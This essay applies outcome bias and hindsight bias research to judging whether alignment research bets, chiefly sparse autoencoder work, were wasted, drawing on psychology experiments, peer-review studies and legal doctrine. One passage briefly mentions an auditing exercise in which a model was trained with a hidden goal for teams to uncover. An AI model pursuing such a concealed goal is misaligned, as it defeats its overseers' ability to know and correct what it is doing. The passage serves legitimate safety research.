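# Outcome bias and hindsight in judging alignment research bets as wasted

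## What is being judged when a research bet is called wasted

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a decision whose result they already know. Outcome bias is rating the decision by its result, even when the person judging knows everything relevant that the decider knew. Hindsight bias is believing the result was more predictable than it was. Both errors matter in AI alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, because much of that work consists of research bets. A research bet is a decision to spend money, staff or time on a line of research whose result is uncertain. When the research disappoints, people often say its backers wasted their effort.

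In a well-known case from March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how language models work by examining their internals, announced that it would stop prioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the moment. SAEs are a technique for breaking a model's internal state into readable concepts, and the team had worked on them for much of the previous year. It made the decision after trying SAEs on a practical task and finding that a much simpler method did better. In the announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but said that SAEs were not useless and that they could imagine coming back to them.

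Later that year, Neel Nanda, who runs the team, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people had often misread the post as a claim that SAEs don't work. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga describes hearing that claim, along with a hint that people should work on something else, and calls it an overcorrection.

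The announcement is weak evidence about whether the field was right to start working on SAEs. In March 2025 the team decided where its next months of work should go, based on the evidence it had by then. The field's early decisions to work on SAEs came in 2022 and 2023, before any of the test results existed. The team could be right to stop in 2025 whether or not starting had been a mistake. Nanda's view is that SAEs might have been a game changer and "were worth a lot of effort in case they would be". That is the right sort of claim, since it concerns the odds and the stakes. But he made it after the fact, about a bet he had backed himself, so it needs checking against what people knew and wrote at the time.

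### The techniques behind the cases

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers can read every activation, but raw lists of numbers are opaque to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where concepts often correspond to directions. In Nanda's example, one direction tracks whether a model is going to refuse a request.

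A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one such direction. The researcher collects texts that have some property (harmful requests, say) and texts that lack it, runs the model on both, and records the activations. A standard statistical method then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. Probes are an old method, and they are easy to train and take little compute. But the researcher has to know in advance what to look for and supply labelled examples of it.

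A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation list *a* as a sum, *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction from a large learned dictionary and each *f* is the strength with which that direction is active. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding *a* accurately while keeping almost all of the *f* values at zero. Dictionaries of around 100,000 directions are common, and the largest that Nanda had seen by 2025 had 12 to 16 million. A researcher reads the texts that activate a direction and tries to name the concept. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, but training for sparsity doesn't guarantee this. In Nanda's example, a direction for "starts with E" is inactive on the word "elephant", because the elephant direction already implies the first letter and using one direction is sparser than using two.

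Contrast-consistent search (CCS) also works without labels, but has the narrower aim of detecting whether a model internally treats a statement as true. The researcher writes out a yes-or-no question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the model's activations for both versions. CCS then looks for a direction in the activations that assigns the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that fit a statement and its negation, by minimising (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)². The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second pushes the smaller one towards zero. Without the second term, answering 50% to everything would score perfectly. CCS was attractive because it might work on questions that humans could not answer.

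### Decisions, results and the two biases

Every research bet has a decision date, the day someone decided to make it. Its ex ante quality is how good the decision was given the evidence and options available that day. Its ex post result is what the decision led to, as known at a stated later date. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards on its first page. Edwards held that all real decisions are bets and that grading them "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

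One of the gambles that Baron and Hershey put to students makes this concrete. A man can have $200 for certain, or an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of nothing, with a fair roulette wheel to settle it. The gamble pays $240 on average (0.8 × $300), so for someone who can afford to lose the $200 it is the better choice. Now lower the chance of winning to 50%. The average falls to $150, and the sure $200 is better. Taking the gamble can then turn out in four ways:

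| | He wins $300 | He wins nothing |
|---|---|---|
| He gambles at 80% | Good decision, good result (80 times in 100) | Good decision, bad result (20 times in 100) |
| He gambles at 50% | Bad decision, good result (50 times in 100) | Bad decision, bad result (50 times in 100) |

Someone who judged only by the winnings would praise half the people who took the bad gamble and fault a fifth of those who took the good one.

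Research bets are often long shots. A project with a one-in-ten chance of a result worth thirty times its cost returns three times its cost on average, but it still fails nine times in ten, so a good decision to take such a bet will usually have a bad result. However, the odds of a research project have to be estimated, and "it was a long shot" can excuse almost any failure unless the estimate was sound.

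Knowing the result can distort a judge's grade in two ways, which Baron and Hershey draw as separate arrows. It can change how probable the judge thinks the result was, which then changes the grade. Hindsight bias works this way. It can also change the grade directly, without changing the judged probability. Baron and Hershey set out to isolate this second effect by telling their subjects the odds.

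In 2023, a hypothetical reviewer would have given SAEs a 20% chance of transforming interpretability and considered the bet worthwhile. In 2025, the reviewer says that the chance was never above 5% and that anyone could have seen that. This is hindsight bias if nothing new has come to light about the evidence available in 2023. A second reviewer still says 20% and still agrees about the resources required and the possible gains, but rates the decision lower because the bet didn't work out, which is outcome bias. A record of the 2023 forecast would correct the first reviewer's error but not the second's, because the second never disputed the number. Both errors can occur together, and each then lowers the rating of the decision.

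### Four charges

"Wasted" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Calling a bet wasted can mean that it was bad when it was made. The evidence for that charge has to date from before the decision: the results then in print, the objections critics had already raised, the expected cost, and the other projects open to the same people. Smith and colleagues write that the large investment in SAEs was most justified under the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. Whether the early bets were good therefore depends largely on how reasonable that hope was at the time, which a disappointing test in 2025 can't settle by itself.

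Another complaint is that the work went on too long. Each renewal of a project is a new bet, made with more evidence than the one before, and the money already spent no longer counts for or against it. To support the complaint, a critic needs a dated sequence of results and a point in it at which continuing had become worse than the alternatives. It also matters whether an easy test was available that nobody ran. In its December 2025 retrospective, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the same Google DeepMind team comes close to admitting this kind of mistake. The team writes that it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed faster had it measured SAEs on practical tasks, rather than by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. But it says this "in hindsight", and how visible the better measure was in early 2024 remains an open question.

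The word "over-invested" in the March 2025 announcement expresses a different criticism, that too many people made the same bet. Each of them may have decided sensibly, but the first few teams to try a promising technique learn more than the fiftieth. Nanda calls SAEs "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024, in a field of a couple of hundred people. He also says that one project, a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took about 20 petabytes of storage. *Gemma Scope*, the team's 2024 technical report on that release, puts the computing power at over 20% of what went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. These figures show that the investment was large, but showing that it was too large requires estimating what the last people to join added and what they would have done elsewhere. There is little evidence about either. Smith and colleagues offered their view as speculation,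 and Nanda says that he wrote the post slightly provocatively, to help the field shift. Google DeepMind found it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people were trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, which is a related question.

The last charge, that the work produced nothing of use, concerns only the ex post result. Judging it requires comparing performance on real tasks against a baseline, the simpler existing method that a new one must beat to be worth using. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs occasionally won on single datasets, but adding them to a set of baseline methods brought no consistent gain, and simple methods matched them at jobs where they had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. The paper left open whether SAEs help elsewhere, and in some cases they have. In one exercise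 at the AI company Anthropic, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and set several teams to find it, and a team with SAEs finished first. Sam Marks, who worked on the exercise, later noted that a plain semantic search also did well at the task, which makes the result somewhat weaker evidence for SAEs.

Marks also disputes what Google DeepMind's negative result showed. He thinks even a perfect SAE might not have beaten an ordinary probe on that task, so the failure is weaker evidence against SAEs than against the idea that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few readable concepts. Nanda replied that he changed his mind because of several failed applications and known flaws in SAEs, and that the probing test was only part of this evidence. He added that a tool people defend as practical should help with practical tasks. On the evidence they cite, "nothing of use" is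 too strong, but "much less than people hoped" fits anyone who hoped for a complete and precise list of a model's concepts. Marks had less reason to be disappointed because he had expected only a rough and partial tool.

The answer also depends on the date, because the ex post result of the SAE bet is still changing, while the evidence available to someone deciding in 2023 is fixed. In October 2026, Garg (2026), working with Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and others, reported in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that larger SAEs keep many of the features that smaller ones find, and concluded that scaling SAEs up looks promising. Cammarata draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. SAEs rest on the premise that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire who helped establish that premise, now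 argues that he and others misread the evidence for it. If he is right, researchers can study many neurons directly and have less need of SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give this some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Yet they also list SAEs among the foundations of most interpretability tools in use today. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved over the past year from decomposing models completely towards work that should help safety immediately or within 18 months.

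## How knowing the result changes the grade

Psychologists have measured both biases with similar experiments. They give several groups the same description of an event or decision but tell each group a different ending. Participants then estimate a probability in studies of hindsight bias, or rate the decision in studies of outcome bias. The groups differ only in the ending they heard, so any systematic difference in their answers must come from it.

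### How predictable a result seems afterwards

The experimental design for studying hindsight bias comes from Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. One event was a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the campaign had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. All five groups then judged how probable each outcome had been in light of the passage.

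| What the group read about the ending | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate without peace | Stalemate with peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| The British won | 57.2% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| The Gurkhas won | 30.3% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate without peace | 25.7% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Stalemate with peace | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

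Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, and made 24 comparisons. In every one, the group told that an ending had happened gave it a higher probability than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average and 23.4 at most. Hearing the ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, but only about 2% called it certain.

Doubling the odds of failure can make a long shot look like a much worse bet. In the earlier example of a project with a one-in-ten chance of returning thirty times its cost, the odds of failure are 9 to 1. If news of the failure doubled them to 18 to 1, the chance of success would seem to have been about 5%, and the average return would look like 1.6 times the cost instead of three times. The real shift may well be smaller, because Fischhoff found a weaker effect for more expected outcomes, and people already expect a long shot to fail. His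 outcomes had foresight probabilities between 6% and 44%. By the same pattern, a long shot's success would look much more predictable than it was.

The first experiment doesn't by itself prove that anyone made a mistake. A person who hears that the Gurkhas won could reasonably conclude that mountain weather matters more in war than they had thought. Fischhoff therefore set a task with a known right answer. He told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. If they had succeeded, their answers would have matched the uninformed group's. Instead they rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher on average, which was not significantly less than the 10.8-point difference in the first experiment.

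In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere who hadn't heard the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. Fischhoff concluded that people either don't notice how the result changed their judgment or can't undo the change. This task is the closest to judging a research bet, because a critic of a 2023 decision also has to work out how things looked to other people who didn't know the result.

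People also misremember their own forecasts once they know the result. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall the probabilities they had given. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. A critic who remembers always having doubted SAEs, or a backer who remembers always having thought of them as a gamble, may be misremembering in the same way.

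Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) asked whether the same thing happens with scientific results. Participants read descriptions of several experiments. Some were then told the results, while others considered the same results as possibilities. Those who were told the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. Slovic and Fischhoff had in mind observers who dismiss a study as unnecessary because its finding was predictable. That complaint is close to calling a disappointing research bet a waste, although they tested judgments of single experiments, not of programmes that ran for years.

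Attempts to repeat these studies have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias. The average answers with and without the ending were 0.6 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.60), where the standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. The team also repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments with 608 people. FORRT's online record of replications lists this attempt as a success, with *d* = 0.40, in its entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

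Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, however, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the ending. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only *d* = 0.12. Their reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided around 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint. FORRT's entry on the 1975 paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two failed replications and one success. The second failure, by Pinto in 2024, also concerned depressive symptoms and has a summary almost identical to that of Seda's study, so it probably comes from the same project.

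The Brazilian result suggests that one added sentence about a remote event may move some people very little. The bias as a whole is harder to dismiss, because the evidence goes well beyond this one task. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers featuring it, on subjects as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. However, a count of papers doesn't measure the size of the effect, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.12 is too wide to justify correcting a particular verdict by a fixed amount.

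### Ratings when the odds are fixed

Baron and Hershey stated the odds in each case they described, so that hindsight bias could not account for a difference in the ratings.

Baron and Hershey's best-known case is a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. They asked students to rate the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

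The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Only 20 students took part, but each rated 15 medical decisions, including seven pairs that differed only in the result. Across those pairs, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. When the ratings differed, the successful version got the higher rating almost five times as often as the unsuccessful one.

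Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, and a student who sees both versions can guess what the experiment is about. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people and showed each of them only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10). When the patient himself made the choice, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). These effects are large, perhaps partly because Aiyer and colleagues checked people's attention by asking whether the operation had succeeded before they rated the decision, which drew their attention to the result.

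It is also hard to call this whole gap a bias, because most people in the 2023 study thought the result *should* count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said it definitely or probably should not. Among them the effect was *d* = 0.64, but with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

There seem to be two groups of judges. Some believe that the quality of a decision depends partly on its result, and would defend that view if challenged. Others reject that view, but knowing the result still changes their grades. When someone calls SAE research a waste, it helps to find out which group they belong to. Someone in the first group needs an argument about what a grade is for, while someone in the second already accepts that argument and needs a way to apply it.

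Aiyer and colleagues also point out that neither they nor Baron and Hershey had a group that rated the decision without hearing any result. The two studies therefore can't show whether a death lowers the grade, a success raises it, or both. So when people call failed bets "wasted", they may be grading those bets fairly and grading the successful ones too generously.

A reader might still suspect that the physician knew something the description left out. To avoid this problem in the roulette gamble, Baron and Hershey told 40 students that the man knew nothing more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble at 80% scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings of the safe choice also depended on how the gamble would have turned out. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. If research works the same way, the backers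 of one method may lose credit because a rival method did well, even if nobody could have foreseen that result.

The bias gets smaller among people who reject it in principle, but doesn't disappear. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey used decision ratings only from students who said that results shouldn't count, and made clear that the physician who chose the operation did not perform it. The gap was then 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, compared with 3.5 to 5 points in an earlier experiment with similar cases. The same students' predictions of the physician's future competence also shifted with the result.

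Funders grade past bets largely to decide whom to back next, and Baron and Hershey's last experiment resembles that situation. They asked 111 students to imagine that a fellow student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red cards and 26 black, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the fellow student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck held fewer reds, but less sense after a red one.

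Baron and Hershey then measured whether their subjects had become more or less willing to let this person choose for them again. After two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing. About half didn't change in either case. Most of those who did change became more willing to let the person who had decided worse choose for them, or less willing to let the one who had decided better.

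### Peer reviewers and mock jurors

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises the study. The team wrote two versions of a manuscript about an invented trial of two ways of giving antibiotics to surgery patients. In one version, one treatment did better than the other, and in the second there was no difference. The rest of the text was the same. Both versions contained five deliberate errors in the same places, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript at some point that year, but not which one it was. Of the 238 who received it, 210 sent back a review.

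97.3% of reviewers recommended the positive version for publication, compared with 80.0% for the other version. Reviewers may have had a good reason for this preference, since a positive finding may be more useful to readers. Vernon Tolo, the editor of one of the two journals, said in Fox News' *Journal experts prefer splashy findings* that surgeons are more eager to see something in print if it could change their practice.

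Usefulness can't explain the scores for the methods section, though. Reviewers gave it 8.24 on average in the positive version and 7.53 in the null version, although the text was identical. Both groups missed most of the five planted errors, but reviewers of the positive version found fewer, 0.41 on average compared with 0.85. Reviewers who saw a null result seem to have looked harder. If the same happens with research bets, people will look harder for flaws in a failed programme and miss similar flaws in a successful one.

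It is less clear how much this affects what gets published. The preference was strong at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) had found that *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* accepted real submissions with positive and non-positive results at similar rates. *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, which studied other submissions, found that the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive results, but the interval of 0.87 to 1.96 is consistent with either no preference or a considerable one.

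These two studies are a weaker test of bias than the invented trial because real manuscripts differ in more than their findings. But they measured the final decision, in which editors can correct for their reviewers' bias. The second journal's editor, Richard Brand, said he looks carefully at any advice to reject a well-designed study that found no difference.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave people an explicit rule for telling a good decision from a bad one. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. They told the students that, because a flood would do $1 million of damage, the operator was worth the money only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10%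 a year.

One group heard the evidence in a planning hearing, before any flood. Six of its 25 members (24%) voted to hire an operator. A second group heard almost identical evidence in a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these 26 students, 15 (57.7%) held the city liable, even though the judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its choice.

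A third group heard the trial with an added warning. At the start, and again before the verdict, the judge asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The second time, he also reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and that the flood might not have happened at all. Fourteen of the 25 (56.0%) still held the city liable, so the warning had almost no effect. Groups of this size are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but Fischhoff (2025) writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

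The warning's failure is discouraging for anyone who hopes that knowing about the bias will protect them. Many alignment researchers read the forum LessWrong, where the page *Hindsight bias* describes the Gurkha experiment, so readers of that page have in effect had the warning. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the warning failed because people were only invited to imagine other outcomes, whereas the methods that had worked better made people write something down.

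One weakness of their study is that a trial invites blame in a way that a planning hearing doesn't, which may explain some of the difference. The flood estimates would also fit students reaching a verdict first and then picking a number above or below 10% to match. Students who held the city liable put the yearly chance of a flood at 17.8% on average, close to the 15.9% given by those in the planning hearing who wanted the operator. Those who sided with the city gave about 7% in both settings. If critics of a research bet also start from a verdict, the chance they now say they would have given it in 2023 may only reflect that verdict.

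### Why results have this effect

Fischhoff's explanation for hindsight bias is that as soon as people hear a result, they fit it together with everything else they know about the case and give more weight to the facts that point towards it. His students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale, and their ratings depended on the ending. The passage said, for example, that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated this fact 5.78, those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11, and those who read no ending rated it 4.28.

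The students who had to ignore the ending believed they would have seen the importance of such facts without it. If the same is true of SAEs, someone who knows the 2025 results would find early signs of trouble more telling, and early successes less telling, than most readers did in 2023.

Fischhoff also considered two other explanations. People may reason backwards from the ending, as if solving a maze from the exit, and so miss the places where events could have gone another way. Or they may start from a probability of 100%, since the event did happen, and adjust downwards too little. He preferred the sense-making explanation because it best explains why people don't notice the change, but his experiments didn't test the explanations against each other.

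Later research on memory has treated the bias as a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), who had people estimate values and then taught them some of the true ones. People's memories of their own estimates moved towards the truth even when they had learned only the values of other objects in the same domain. Their estimates for new objects also improved. People seem to use their improved general knowledge to reconstruct their old estimates, which would make the bias hard to avoid for anyone who has kept up with a field. An interpretability researcher who has read every sparse autoencoder paper since 2023 might have particular trouble remembering what it was reasonable to believe before those papers came out.

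These accounts concern probabilities, so they can't explain why ratings change when the odds are fixed. Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn a useful rule, that bad results tend to come from bad decisions, and keep applying it even when they already know everything relevant. They also suggest that a result draws people's attention to the arguments it supports. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death stands out as an argument against operating, and it still stands out when people try to ignore the death.

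To test the salience explanation, they asked 41 students how important various arguments for and against each decision were. When a physician had chosen surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments for it if it had succeeded. The result didn't shift these weights when the patient had chosen, or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, but it still affected how those decisions were rated. Salience can therefore be only part of the explanation.

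Some of the students' comments suggest that they saw luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good result showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions". Anyone who believes this will find it reasonable to trust the winner of a fair draw with the next draw.

Beliefs about what other people would choose may also contribute to the effect. Aiyer and colleagues found that people who read that the operation had succeeded were somewhat more inclined to think that most others would have chosen it too. This belief accounted for about 15% of the effect of the result on the rating. The analysis was exploratory, and they say it needs repeating.

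### Would research funders do the same?

None of these experiments tested people who fund research or choose between research programmes. Aiyer and colleagues' survey of later work on outcome bias lists areas ranging from medicine and finance to professional sport, but not research funding. The nearest evidence on professionals comes from those other fields. Basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that it was almost uninformative. Investment results affected people's trust in financial agents even when they were due to chance alone. One study of medical decisions suggested that senior people show less of the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier research in which surgeons and physicians showed hindsight bias about cases in their own field.

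Given this record, research funders are probably susceptible too, though the size of the effect could be very different. The students had a few minutes and a paragraph to read, whereas a funder may have months to reach a verdict and a file of old proposals to consult. But a funder may also have a reputation at stake or a rival programme to defend. Unlike the spin of a fair roulette wheel, which gives no information about the person who bet on it, the failure of a research project can be evidence of what its backers knew or neglected to check.

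## When the result is fair evidence about the decision

A judge can learn about a decision from its result only if something about the decision was still unclear. Baron and Hershey therefore sort information by who has it. Actor information is what only the decider knew when making the decision, such as an unpublished pilot experiment behind a research bet. Judge information is what only the later judge knows, such as a test that another team ran two years later, and it normally includes the result. Joint information is what both know, such as a paper published before the decision.

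The result has no direct bearing on the quality of the decision, because the decider didn't have it. But it can be evidence of actor information, meaning what the decider knew and the judge doesn't. A judge who doesn't know what odds the decider faced can reasonably put the odds of failure higher after a failure than after a success. If the judge knows nothing except the result, Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to presume that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision. They also discuss an earlier study in which nurses read about mistakes by other nurses, such as leaving a bed railing down. Learning that harm had followed changed how probable the nurses thought it had been. This may have been hindsight bias, but it may also have been reasonable, because a fall is some evidence of whether the patient was alert or sleeping badly, which a nurse on the ward could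 have seen and the readers couldn't.

*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) gives two conditions for using a result as evidence about the decision. The decider may have been in a position to know the odds, and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal all the information that position gave them. A laboratory that ran early tests of a method and never released them would meet both. Someone who bet on a fair roulette wheel would meet only the first, since everybody knows the odds and the bettor has nothing to reveal.

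### A test from the law of evidence

Courts often judge decisions that turned out badly, and they disagree about whether jurors should hear the result. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot and killed an unarmed driver after the driver reached into his coat. Most judges on a US appeals court held that the lack of a weapon was irrelevant, because the officer couldn't have known about it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

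The legal scholar Maggie Wittlin opens *Hindsight Evidence* (2016) with this case. In her account, a result is evidence about a decision to the extent that a bad decision was more likely than a good one to produce it. By this test the dissenters had a point, because an unarmed man is less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun.

The test can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the decision was good divided by its probability if the decision was bad. (Wittlin inverts the ratio, which leads to the same answer.) Multiplying the earlier odds that the decision was good by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of one leaves them unchanged. In Wittlin's example, half of all decisions are good, good decisions turn out well 75% of the time, and bad decisions turn out badly 75% of the time. The ratio for a bad result is 25/75, or one third, so a bad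 result lowers the chance that the decision was good from 50% to 25%.

Research bets fail much more often than that. Suppose that good ones fail 80% of the time and bad ones 95%. These rates are invented, but they are the kind of rates that "long shot" implies. A judge who starts at even odds can picture 200 bets:

| | Fail | Succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good bets | 80 | 20 |
| 100 bad bets | 95 | 5 |
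| Chance that the bet was good | 46% | 80% |

The ratio for a failure is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which barely changes the judge's estimate. For a success it is 0.20/0.05, or 4. Failure is weak evidence here because it was the likely result whether the bet was good or bad. The judge's estimates also have to average out at the original 50%, and there are seven times as many failures as successes (175 against 25). Each failure therefore lowers the estimate by about 4 points, a seventh of the 30 points by which each success raises it.

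Even if every bad bet failed, a single failure would lower the chance that the bet was good only to 44%. If good bets succeed only one time in ten, the lowest possible figure is 47%. The estimate after a success depends much more on how often bad bets succeed. If they succeeded 10% of the time instead of 5%, a success would raise the chance to 67% instead of 80%, while a failure would still leave it at 47%. One failed long shot is therefore very weak evidence of a bad decision, while one success is stronger evidence of a good decision, but only if bad bets rarely succeed.

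All this assumes that bad bets are more likely to fail, which isn't always true. Wittlin compares a treatment that costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient's life with one that costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. A court can't tell from whether the patient lives which treatment struck the right balance between cost and benefit. Similarly, a research bet may be bad because it costs too much or because fifty teams are already making it, and its failure isn't evidence of either fault. If the typical bad bet is a timid project that fails only 40% of the time, a failure even raises the chance that the bet was good, from 50% to 67%.

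Someone judging a bet can also count its failure twice. Wittlin discusses this problem for negligence trials, where every plaintiff claims an injury. Careless drivers are more common among drivers who have had a collision than among all drivers. Learning of a collision should therefore raise a juror's estimate that the driver was careless if the juror started from the rate among all drivers, but not if the juror started from the rate among drivers in collisions, which already reflects it. People rarely call a successful project wasted, so a critic whose sense of the usual odds of a bad decision comes from arguments about waste has already counted the failure.

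### How the bet failed

Someone judging a decision usually knows more than the fact that it failed. Wittlin compares two bad results of surgery, a sponge left inside the patient and a fatal heart attack. The heart attack is worse for the patient, but the sponge is much stronger evidence of malpractice, because careful surgical teams almost never leave one behind, while heart attacks follow careful and careless surgery at more similar rates. In extreme cases, the legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") allows a jury to find negligence from the type of accident alone, as when a car runs off an empty road.

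The research equivalent of the sponge is a flaw that an easy check would have exposed at the start. Suppose 4 of the 100 good bets fail this way, because good deciders usually run such checks, and 40 of the 100 bad bets do. The other failures come from surprises about how models work. The overall failure rates are still 80% for the good bets and 95% for the bad ones.

| How the bet turned out | Good bets | Bad bets | Chance that the bet was good |
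|---|---|---|---|
| It failed on a flaw that a cheap check would have exposed | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| It failed because of a surprise about how models work | 76 | 55 | 58% |
| It succeeded | 20 | 5 | 80% |

With these numbers, a failure of the first kind is strong evidence against the decider. A failure caused by a surprise is slight evidence in the decider's favor, because careless bets often fail in the first way. Wittlin discusses a similar case in which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry. If the weather behaved in a way that no meteorologist of the time could have understood, a good forecaster was no more likely than a bad one to get it right, so the dry day is no evidence about the forecaster's skill.

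Critics can easily put a failure in the wrong row, because once a flaw has come to light, the check for it looks obvious, even though it may have been one of dozens that the team could have run at the start. Fischhoff's students showed the same distortion when they rated a fact as more relevant if it fitted the ending. A critic who calls a check easy and obvious needs evidence from before the decision date, such as a paper that had already recommended it or a team that had run it on a similar method, and some idea of how much work it would have taken. Some checks need less foresight than others. Comparing a new method with the best existing baseline almost always makes sense, but a team would check whether a "starts with E" direction stays inactive on the word "elephant" only if it already suspected that training for sparsity might cause this.

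Wittlin also accepts the size of a loss as evidence. If an adviser recommends a "safe" investment and it loses 2% of its value, the client has little reason to suspect negligence, but a loss of 99% may be a sign of fraud. The size of a loss is a poor guide in research, because a competent team can spend its whole budget and find nothing.

### The case for trusting hindsight

So far the result has been evidence about whether a decision was good. It can also affect an earlier step, the judge's view of what the evidence supported at the time. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that letting the result shift this view is often perfectly rational, for two reasons.

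A result can be evidence about what the earlier evidence was. Jurors in a trial over a train derailment see only part of what a long-serving railway employee saw. Because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the derailment makes it more likely that the employee's unreported observations pointed towards danger. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about actor information.

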